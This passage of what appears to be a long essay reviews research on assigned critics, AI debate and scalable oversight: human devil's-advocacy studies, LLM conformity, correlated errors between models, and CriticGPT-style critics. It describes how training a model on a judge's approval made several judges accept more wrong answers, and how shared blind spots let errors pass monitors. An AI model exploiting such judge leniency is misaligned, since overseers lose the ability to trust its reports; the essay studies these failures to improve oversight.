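Much of this research compares devil's advocacy, in which someone attacks a proposed plan, with dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a rival plan. These techniques roughly correspond to an AI critic and an AI debate. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* that past studies found both techniques better than relying on an expert without any built-in conflict.

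It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry to the field in 1969. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry. Results also depended on whether participants took an active or passive part, and a judge who reads a debate is closer to a passive participant.

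Collins is less favourable in *Improving deliberation*, where he calls the research on devil's advocates mixed but accepts that there is some evidence they help.

These findings conflict with Nemeth's less than they seem to, because they compare an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere dissenter. An appointed critic can be worse than a sincere dissenter and still be much better than no critic. For AI oversight, the comparison with no critic is usually the relevant one. An expert whose recommendation goes unopposed is in much the same position as the AI in a consultancy, and a developer who wants an objection generally has no sincere dissenter to call on.

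The findings still conflict somewhat, because Nemeth's devil's advocates did not significantly improve the number or quality of solutions. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. A critic who exposes a false assumption in a plan can help people judge that plan without making them more inventive. If so, the strategy research is the better guide for debate, where the judge has to evaluate answers rather than think of new ones.

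Sincere disagreement doesn't reliably improve decisions either. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand. But *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles on disagreement among top managers, notes that four decades of research had given inconsistent results, and concludes that firms had not yet gained value from their managers' differing views. Executives who disagree sincerely may also be rivals, or may not listen to one another.

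From 1587, the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Callard defends this arrangement, in which someone had to present the opposing view but nobody had to hold it. She thinks such a critic is well placed to look for facts that others haven't shared, because he is not trying to fit in. After a reform in 1983 reduced the role, Pope John Paul II canonised more people than the Church had in the previous four hundred years.

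That number alone does not show that any of the new canonizations were mistaken, and the devil's advocate had been only one part of a procedure that could take centuries. Nemeth prefers what the Church did later, when it considered Mother Teresa and invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and sincerely believed it. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny.

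### Why a believer might do better

One explanation is that listeners discount a role-player. Nemeth points out that listeners can't persuade a role-player to change position, so they have less reason to engage. Her experiments isolate this explanation well because every dissenter made the same arguments. The difference therefore had to come from what the listeners believed about the speaker.

Assigned dissent may also be weaker because role-players don't try very hard. According to Business Standard's *Book Extract*, on contrarian teams, a devil's advocate has little to gain from swaying the group and can do the job properly while letting the majority refute every objection. Nemeth's experiments can't test this, because the script made every dissenter equally persistent. However, an example she gave in an interview, Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision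 Making*, suggests that effort matters a great deal. At an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, staff choose a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and have to answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as one can get without an actual dissenter, even though the people writing the memo have just decided to buy the stock.

A real dissenter may also know or have noticed something that the others haven't. Nemeth told Schlitz that she did not think real dissenters' advantage came from information. That is a fair reading of her experiments, in which real and appointed dissenters supplied the same information, but it may not hold in ordinary groups, where people often disagree because they know different things.

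The German experiments can't separate these explanations, because a member who really preferred another option may have argued harder, noticed different facts and seemed more credible all at once. Together, the human studies give good evidence that listeners discount a role-player, but they don't show how much of a real dissenter's advantage comes from that discounting and how much from better arguments.

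### A language model as devil's advocate

A language model can play devil's advocate without the risk to its standing in the group that a human volunteer would face. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tried this with 48 people in 12 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. The groups discussed which employee to promote and which contract partner to choose, with 20 minutes for each. The seniors' instructions emphasised stability, while the junior's favoured an ambitious choice.

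Every group did one task unaided and the other with a system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. After about every eight messages, the system summarised the emerging consensus and posted a counterargument, often as Socratic questions. A separate component checked that the system did not repeat itself. Participants then rated the experience on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Without the AI | With the AI | Statistically significant? |
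|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 5.38 | 5.65 | No |
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.10 | 5.55 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 5.31 | 5.89 | Yes |
| Mental workload | 3.93 | 4.12 | No |

Juniors gained the most in satisfaction with the outcome, from 4.08 to 4.96. But they did not become significantly more comfortable speaking up, which was the main change Lee and colleagues had hoped for. With only 12 juniors, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

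The study also gives no evidence that the groups chose better. Each task offered a stable, an ambitious and a compromise option, with no right answer, and satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy. Wen and colleagues showed that people can come to approve more of a model's programs while the programs' correctness hardly changes. Lee and colleagues note that earlier conversational agents criticised AI recommendations effectively but struggled to counter an opinion that a group already shared.

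### Dissent among language models

Nemeth told Schlitz that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger can free people from that power even when the challenger is wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to make a simple visual judgement after several of his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the accomplices.

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a version of Asch's experiment on four families of small open models: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. For factual questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then showed the model a conversation in which up to nine earlier participants had all given the same wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to it.

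All the models conformed to some extent, and more so as the majority grew. They were more likely to switch when they had been less confident in their original answer. Across 57 subjects in a multiple-choice test, one Llama model tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.777). Adding more earlier participants had little effect on that model when they gave a random mix of wrong answers, so the harm came from unanimity and not just from seeing mistakes.

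The team then added one participant who gave a different wrong answer. This reduced conformity substantially in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and less in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with. The added participant's answer was false, insincere and offered without argument, but it counts as informative dissent by the definition used here because it helped the models keep to the correct answers they had given alone.

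The gain in accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. Each model had already answered them correctly, so anything that sent it back to its first answer made it more accurate. If the model had been wrong and the majority right, the same dissenter could have made it less accurate. Dissent made the models more independent of the majority, which is useful only when their own answers are better than the majority's.

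The experiment is also dated. Its models had between seven and nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and their rates of conformity are a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026. Developers have since built dissenters that argue as well as vote, such as RedDebate's agent that always disagrees. The finding matters most for systems in which models see one another's answers before they vote, including any jury of AI judges that discusses a case. It matters less for a single judge who reads two opposing debaters, because that judge faces no majority.

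### When the judge knows that the critic was assigned

Nemeth's participants had already settled on a low sum and had an opinion to defend, whereas the judge in a debate usually has no announced answer to protect. If both debaters argue assigned sides, any discount the judge makes for role-playing applies to both. But when a proposer faces an assigned critic, a human judge might well dismiss the critic, because only the proposer appears to be giving its own answer.

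A judge can reasonably discount the fact that an assigned critic has objected, but not the content of the objection. When the judge can run a test, as with the faulty function, the critic's role doesn't affect the result. Discounting does more harm in subjects where checking takes an hour of careful thought, because the judge may decide that a role-player's objection isn't worth that time.

A developer could try to avoid this by hiding the assignment. Nemeth's results suggest that people would then think harder about the other side. But they would also take each objection as a sign that the critic had found something wrong. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 functions were sound, so a critic that objected to all 100 would mislead such a judge 60 times. It would be better to tell the judge about the role and give the critic more freedom to agree. The human experiments can't show whether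 a model acting as judge would discount role-players as people do, but a developer could easily test this by including or leaving out the line in the prompt that discloses the assignment.

A trained critic should be less prone to lack of effort than a human devil's advocate, who often has nothing to gain by winning. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues earned more reward with every vote it took from the proposer. The closest human equivalent is red teaming, in which teams compete to defeat each other. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recommend it as a stronger form of devil's advocacy. Nemeth, writing in Spirituality & Health, doubts that such variants can reproduce real dissent, because they still lack authenticity. But that objection concerns how listeners react, and a judge who checks the arguments has less need to care whether the speaker believes them.

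The information explanation applies to AI models almost unchanged. Telling a model to disagree may make it search harder, but it doesn't give the model facts or ways of reasoning that the proposer lacks. The minority members in the German experiments had formed a different view on their own before the discussion. A copy of the proposer has no such view, even when a developer tells it to object.

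## Does a critic from the same training process judge independently?

The main objection to assigned critics starts from the fact that a copy of the proposer has no view of its own. It has three premises:

1. A role changes what a model says, not what it knows.
2. Models that share weights or training data share blind spots, so a critic will tend to miss the errors that a closely related proposer makes.
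3. A critic that must always object gives the judge no information by objecting.

If all three premises are true, the judge learns little from the critic that the proposer could not have supplied. Mill anticipates the premise about roles when he complains about teachers who put the other side's case in their own words. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument about blind spots in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They warn that as developers use models to evaluate and train other models, weaknesses the models share may go unnoticed. Spiro (2026) makes a similar argument about forecasting in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, where someone who consults three AI models may think they have three opinions. The premise about constant objection follows from elementary probability.

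### What a critic's silence is worth

Suppose a proposer's answers are right 70% of the time, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the critic lets 690 pass, of which 630 are right, and objects to 310, of which 70 are right. The judge learns something useful either way, because the probability that an answer is right rises from 0.7 to about 0.91 (630/690) if the critic lets it pass and falls to about 0.23 (70/310) if the critic objects.

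Now suppose that half of the wrong answers come from a blind spot the critic shares. It misses all 150 of those and still catches 80% of the other 150. That leaves it silent on 180 wrong answers, so its silence raises the probability that an answer is right from 0.7 to only 0.78. Its objections are weaker evidence too. It raises the same 70 false alarms but catches only 120 wrong answers, so an answer it objects to is right with probability 0.37.

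This critic is worse, since it catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, and a single critic that missed 60% of errors at random would also leave the judge at 0.78. Whether the misses are random matters once the developer adds more critics. The table below gives the probability that an answer is right when every critic stays silent, assuming that their false alarms and their other misses are unrelated.

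| Silent critics | Each misses 60% of errors at random | All share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

If the critics share a blind spot, the same 150 wrong answers go unchallenged no matter how many critics there are. Adding a third critic slightly lowers the probability that an unchallenged answer is right, because each critic wrongly objects to some right answers and so leaves fewer of them unchallenged.

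A developer could easily overlook this. If they test the critic on faults they have planted, or on another model's answers, it may catch 80% of the faults. When the critic then raises no objection to an answer from their own proposer, they would put the probability that the answer is correct at 0.91, when it is 0.78.

As in the earlier example with 100 functions, a critic that always objects doesn't change the probability the judge assigns to an answer being right, here 0.7, unless the judge can check the objections. Suppose the critic finds a real fault in 240 of the wrong answers and invents one for every other answer, and the judge can always tell real faults from invented ones. The judge rejects those 240 answers, and the remaining 760 are right with probability 0.92. The only drawback of requiring the critic to object is then the time the judge spends checking. But if the critic has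 the blind spot, it finds only 120 real faults, and the probability drops to 0.80. Checking lets the judge dismiss invented faults, but it doesn't reveal the real ones that the critic misses because of a shared blind spot.

The objection therefore depends mostly on how many errors a proposer and its critic share. The figure of one half was only an illustration.

### How often models make the same mistakes

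Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models in fact agree on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

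Goel and colleagues changed error consistency in two ways. The original measure counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. The new measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement, which suits the question about critics because a critic with a different wrong answer would at least dispute the proposer's. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models split 51–49 and 49–51 between the same two options count as nearly identical, although their top answers differ.

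Observed agreement then becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. For questions with n options, expected agreement is:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1)

p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and the formula assumes that unrelated models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. The same correction as before gives a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which runs from −1 to 1, with unrelated models scoring 0. For example, if two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, they score (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

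The team then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because a more accurate model deserves higher marks and also tends to resemble a good judge. Once the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 and were mostly lower for the larger judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

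A critic that is free to agree must first decide whether an answer is right, as these judges do. If it is lenient towards mistakes it would have made itself, its failure to object is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models grow more alike as the models become more capable, which suggests the problem may get worse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure on far more models. It counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run from Stanford, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with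 13% by chance.

They also estimated what makes two models err alike. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 5 points. On Helm, accuracy raised the rate by more than 13 points, while a shared developer raised it by only about 2. A critic from another company may therefore be more independent than a copy of the proposer, but if the critic and proposer are both very accurate, they may still share many of their errors.

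Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Measuring a critic's errors is therefore a better way to judge its independence than looking at who made it.

These figures probably overstate how much of the overlap comes from training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree on more than a third of their errors. If the answer key has mistakes, accurate models will also be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Mistakes in the answer key are not a problem for oversight, but tempting options still are, because a critic may choose them too, whatever its training.

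Spiro reports what looks like the strongest evidence of shared errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different developers, each forecast the answers to 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. He concludes that the models act almost as a single source.

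However, his method would produce a high correlation even between unrelated forecasters. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors correlate at 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models reason alike, and the comparison with humans is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation. A better method would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and those that resolved as no.

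A more convincing sign of a shared bias is that all three models in the study overestimated the probability of a "yes" outcome, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. A critic from one of these model families would probably be slow to point out this bias in a proposer from another.

### Errors that transfer to other judges

The studies so far count mistakes made by models that weren't trained to please a judge. If training a model to please one judge produces errors that other judges also miss, a developer can't fix the problem by bringing in another model.

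Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its answers without seeing the solutions and trained on its own verdicts. Training raised its approval of its own answers from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to models that had played no part in the training.

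| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including the two from other families, so the model had learned more than a quirk of its own judgement. But the effect varied by family. The rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 20 to 25 points for the larger Qwen judges, by only 9 for Llama, and by 15 for Gemma, which had already accepted so many that it had little room to get worse.

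The panel of three accepted an answer only if all three judges did, but it still passed 581 of the wrong answers (55%) after training. Zhou calculates that equally lenient judges whose mistakes were unrelated would have passed about 497 (47%). Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge's leniency, and making their verdicts independent would have helped only a little. The leniency was also partly shared, since answers optimized for Qwen3-4B's approval had made Llama and Gemma more lenient as well.

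Zhou measured the 74-point gap between the model's approval and its accuracy under deliberately bad conditions. When the model was allowed to reason before answering, it got most problems right, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. There was no such gap on a test of factual questions that the model usually answered correctly.

In a variation of the experiment that matters for critics, Zhou told the judge to work out the problem again and compare its result with the answer it had been shown. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The same model accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the other one. It could solve the problems, but seeing the other answer had led it away from its own solution.

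This counts against a simple version of the premise about roles. The judge's knowledge did not change, but the order of its work determined whether that knowledge affected the verdict. A developer could likewise ask a critic to solve the problem before it reads the proposer's answer.

Zhou states the method's limit as a bound on false acceptance. If the judge produces its own answer independently and accepts only answers that match it, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Scalable oversight is needed for questions where the judge's error rate is much higher. A critic as capable as the proposer might solve a problem that the judge can't, but if it shares the proposer's blind spot, it will commit to the same wrong answer and then confirm it.

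### Personas, adversaries and mixed families

The easiest way to make a critic different is to describe a different character in its prompt. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on 23 small open models from eleven families, in debates settled by majority vote after three rounds. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies of such systems, voting has become the usual way to settle debates, more by convention than because researchers had compared the alternatives.

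Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. They used each model's internal representation of the descriptions to measure how different the personas in a team were. They then built eleven teams of three for each model, ranging from the most alike to the most varied.

Almost every team whose agents were given personas did worse than a team without them. Teams with three near-identical personas scored about 4 percentage points lower on grade-school mathematics and on an academic knowledge test, and about 7 points lower on commonsense questions. More varied personas recovered some of this loss on the knowledge tests, but the gain was small. More variety had no effect on how often the agents disagreed in their first answers, before they had read one another's. The personas changed how the models wrote without giving them different views of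 which answers were right.

This is the best direct evidence that a role doesn't change what a model knows, but it has limits. The models were small, and a larger one might play a character without losing accuracy. The personas were also styles of thinking, and a Zen master has no particular reason to look for errors. Telling a model to find the fault in an answer gives it a different task, which may matter more than a different personality.

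Models don't reliably follow an instruction to oppose. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), a single model played every member of an assembly that drafted a constitution for AI agents. The researchers ran 40 sessions across six model families, and half of the sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon. With a model from Z-AI, the Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions. With Mistral and Elephant Alpha, it voted for every provision in every session.

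Ricaud and Galushko found that those two Hegemons' opening proposals were already as cooperative as everyone else's. The role had therefore failed before the other members could put any pressure on them, unlike in the conformity experiments, where models gave in to a unanimous majority. A developer who assumes that a critic is hostile because it was prompted to be might mistake its agreement for evidence that an answer withstood real criticism. Counting how often the critic objects to answers known to be wrong would quickly reveal the problem. The study can't show whether the Hegemons that did object were useful, because a draft constitution has no right answer.

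The remaining remedy is to use different models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models from different families or generations. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of one model. This result is consistent with different models having different blind spots.

Another possible explanation is that when the majority of a mixed team is wrong, the team more often includes a dissenter who is right, whereas three copies of one model are more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. That would be a benefit of independence. But a mixed team may also include one model much stronger than the others, in which case its corrections would come from ability. Ferreira and colleagues found that a mixed team's accuracy depended on how capable its members were, not on how much they differed.

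The mixed teams also did slightly worse than a majority vote over nine separate answers from the same three models, with no discussion. The vote beat the debates by an average of 1.04 percentage points, and the debates won in only 83 of 320 comparisons. Most of the benefit of having different models seems to have come from collecting their answers, and discussion added nothing beyond what more answers would have provided.

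A critic from another model family may still be useful. These experiments show that mixing models helps a group find errors, but they don't show how much it would help a judge, because they had no judge who could check an objection and side with the one model that made it.

### Catching as a critic what one missed as an author

The main reply to the objection, as with the faulty function, is that checking is a different task from writing. An author has to get every step right, but a critic needs to find only one wrong step, so even a copy with the same weights might catch a useful share of the proposer's errors.

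A model that makes a slip would probably get the question right on another attempt, while a model with a blind spot gets it wrong nearly every time. A copy of the model can easily correct slips. The experiments by Ferreira and colleagues give a rough idea of how common each kind of error is. Taking the majority answer from nine attempts at each question cut the error rate from 30% to 23% on the academic test, from 27% to 19% on commonsense questions, and from 12% to 9% on grade-school mathematics. About three quarters of the errors remained. The split is only approximate, because these are averages over small models and voting can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it suggests that most of a small model's errors are not slips. To catch those errors, a critic that is a copy of the author would have to read the answer in a way that the author did not.

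*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that models are very good at this. It describes a test for a time when people can no longer write answer keys hard enough for the best models. Eight models each wrote and solved one problem in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models tried to solve the problems, and critics looked for errors. An answer counted as correct if nobody could prove a specific fault in it. Other models judged each disputed claim, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases that split those judges.

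Marro and colleagues compared how well models answer problems with how well they critique answers, using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. By this measure, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered only 15.7% of the problems correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts as a critic. Across all eight models, accuracy as authors ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement with their verdicts as critics was between 88% and 96%. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

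There is reason to doubt the 95.3%. It ranks GPT-3.5 as a better critic than GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, although both of those models solved about 97% of the problems. High agreement can also come from a lopsided set of cases. If 95 of every 100 answers were right, a critic that approved everything would agree with the truth 95% of the time and never catch an error.

The published scores imply that nearly all of the agreements were on the same verdict. Besides agreement (*a*), the team reports F1, a common measure that gives credit for correct verdicts of only one kind, such as "this answer is wrong". If every agreement is of that kind, F1 must equal 2*a*/(1 + *a*). For GPT-3.5 this comes to 1.906/1.953, or 0.976, which is the published score. The scores of the other seven models match the formula to within about 0.001.

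We can't tell from the scores which verdict it was. If the critics were mostly approving right answers, the figures are almost no evidence of their ability to find errors. If most of the verdicts were objections, 95.3% is the share of GPT-3.5's objections that were sound. That would be impressive, but it leaves out the errors GPT-3.5 missed. Neither reading gives the two numbers the judge in the probability example needed, which are the share of wrong answers a critic objects to and the share of right answers it objects to.

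Another result from the same experiment is less encouraging about self-criticism. Before a problem entered the test, the model that wrote it had to check its own solution, and then the other seven models could challenge it. Of the 352 problems, self-criticism eliminated one, the other models eliminated 80, and 271 remained.

This comparison is unfair to self-criticism in two ways. Authors could revise their work after checking it, so they may have fixed some errors before they were counted. There were also seven outside critics, some of them far stronger than the author, and only one had to succeed. All 81 rejected problems came from the four weaker models. The result shows that a weak model's approval of its own work is poor evidence that the work is correct, but not whether an equally weak model from another family would have judged it better.

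Marro and colleagues also looked for errors that every critic had missed. If two surviving answers to the same problem contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 4.2% of all pairs, in 15% to 18% of pairs that included GPT-3.5, and in at most 0.4% of pairs among the four strongest models. They take this as a sign that fewer errors get through as models improve, which may well be right, since the strongest models solved nearly everything. But the test cannot detect errors that two models share, because two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other. Kim and colleagues found these shared errors to be more common among accurate models, and GPT-5.4 may share some of them as well.

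A developer could measure how much shared training weakens a critic by using problems with known solutions. They would mix a proposer's wrong answers with right ones and give them all to two critics, one a copy of the proposer and the other a model from another family that is about as accurate. If the copy caught 40% of the errors and the other model caught 60%, with similar false alarm rates, the 20-point gap would be a fair estimate of the effect of shared training. If the two did equally well, the developer could use the copy and avoid paying for the other model.

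## Do written critiques help people find errors?

A critic that shares some of its proposer's blind spots can still be useful if it catches errors that a human reviewer would miss. In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer reads an answer alongside a list of its possible faults and decides which are real, with no debater defending the answer. OpenAI researchers ran the two best-known experiments on such critics, in 2022 and 2024. The models they used were far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are better evidence of how critiques affect people than of what critics can now find.

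### Learning from human critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries that answered questions about a text, such as where a story was set. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. The team trained the model to imitate more than 15,000 such critiques written by paid labellers, and did not reward it for finding faults. The same model also learned to write the summaries, so the critic had no information that the summary writer lacked.

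Other labellers then listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Labellers working alone found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Labellers who saw critiques found fault with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

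A longer list of faults might only mean that the labellers had accepted bad critiques. To check this, the team had some labellers write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw, and describe that flaw in advance. These writers then looked for the flaw in the other labellers' lists and judged whether the rest of the listed faults were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
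|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Listed faults that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row is the best evidence that the critiques helped, because the flaw was known beforehand. Each percentage in that row has a standard error of about 5 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even with the critiques, the labellers missed more than half of the intended flaws. The figures also imply that they listed more invalid faults per summary, about 0.39 with the critiques and 0.23 without.

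The task was also fairly easy. Labellers needed ten minutes at most and could have found most flaws by reading the text more carefully. The critiques may have worked mainly by reminding them to do so, and a reminder would help less on a problem the reviewer can't solve.

### Detecting a flaw without naming it

Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to classify summaries as flawed or not, without describing the flaw, which let them test whether it could detect more than it could explain. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then compared choosing between them by its yes-or-no judgement with choosing by its critiques. For the critiques, people judged whether each one was valid and how serious the flaw was. If choosing by the yes-or-no judgement gave better answers, the model was detecting flaws that its critiques didn't convey.

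Selecting answers by the model's yes-or-no judgement worked better than selecting them by its critiques for summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model had to make a set of conditions true at once. For summaries, the gap did not shrink in larger models. Critiques worked better for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

The gap resembles Bob's trouble with the ledger, when he could tell that something was wrong but not where. Saunders and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation. The model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tended to be poor and mark the answer down for that. It would then have no specific fault to report, and training it to write better critiques wouldn't close the gap. Under either explanation, a critic that reports no fault may still rate the answer as flawed if a developer asks it a yes-or-no question.

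### Planting bugs to train a critic

Imitation limits a critic to faults that a labeller would have noticed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on Python code. Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
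2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code by overall quality.
4. The team fits a reward function to these rankings and trains the critic on it, as in other RLHF.

The reward therefore still depended on a person's approval, which carried the risks of R-train described earlier. The planted bug made that approval more reliable, because the contractor knew of at least one bug that a good critique had to mention. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, though GPT-4, not people, made that comparison. Unlike the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues, CriticGPT received no reward for defeating the author.

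One test task asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could get past this check, as /safedir2 would, and suggested a safer function. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the task did not require writing to them. A reviewer would have to accept the first comment and discard the second.

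McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had spotted, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time.

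Both comparisons are skewed. The planted bugs resembled the critic's training data, and people had already found all the natural bugs. The contractors also wrote shorter reviews, which McAleese and colleagues consider the main reason the contractors caught fewer bugs. The critic's advantage may therefore come more from persistence than from insight, but it can still help a reviewer who gets tired.

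The researchers then gave contractors the critic's comments as a starting draft. The contractors often deleted some of the comments and less often added their own. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time. Contractors working with the critic missed fewer serious problems than those working alone, and they reported fewer invented problems than the critic did. They were no more thorough than the critic by itself, so they helped mostly by removing false alarms.

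CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed a critique they should have rejected.

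The code experiments also complicate the gap that Saunders and colleagues found. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify programs as tampered with or not. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these classifiers was most confidently wrong, the critics still identified the planted bug about 54% of the time. The critics found flaws that the classifier had missed, so neither training to critique nor training to classify reliably brings out everything a model could detect.

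### More bugs found, fewer right verdicts

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a setting that controls this. Their system generates 28 candidate critiques of a program and picks the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + *k* × number of comments

A larger *k* favours longer critiques. CriticGPT's critiques averaged between two and five comments, depending on the setting. Raters judged that longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. The team did not know which setting would be best for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers.

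A critic that finds more bugs can make a reviewer less accurate. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has to accept or reject 100 programs, of which 20 are faulty and 80 are sound.

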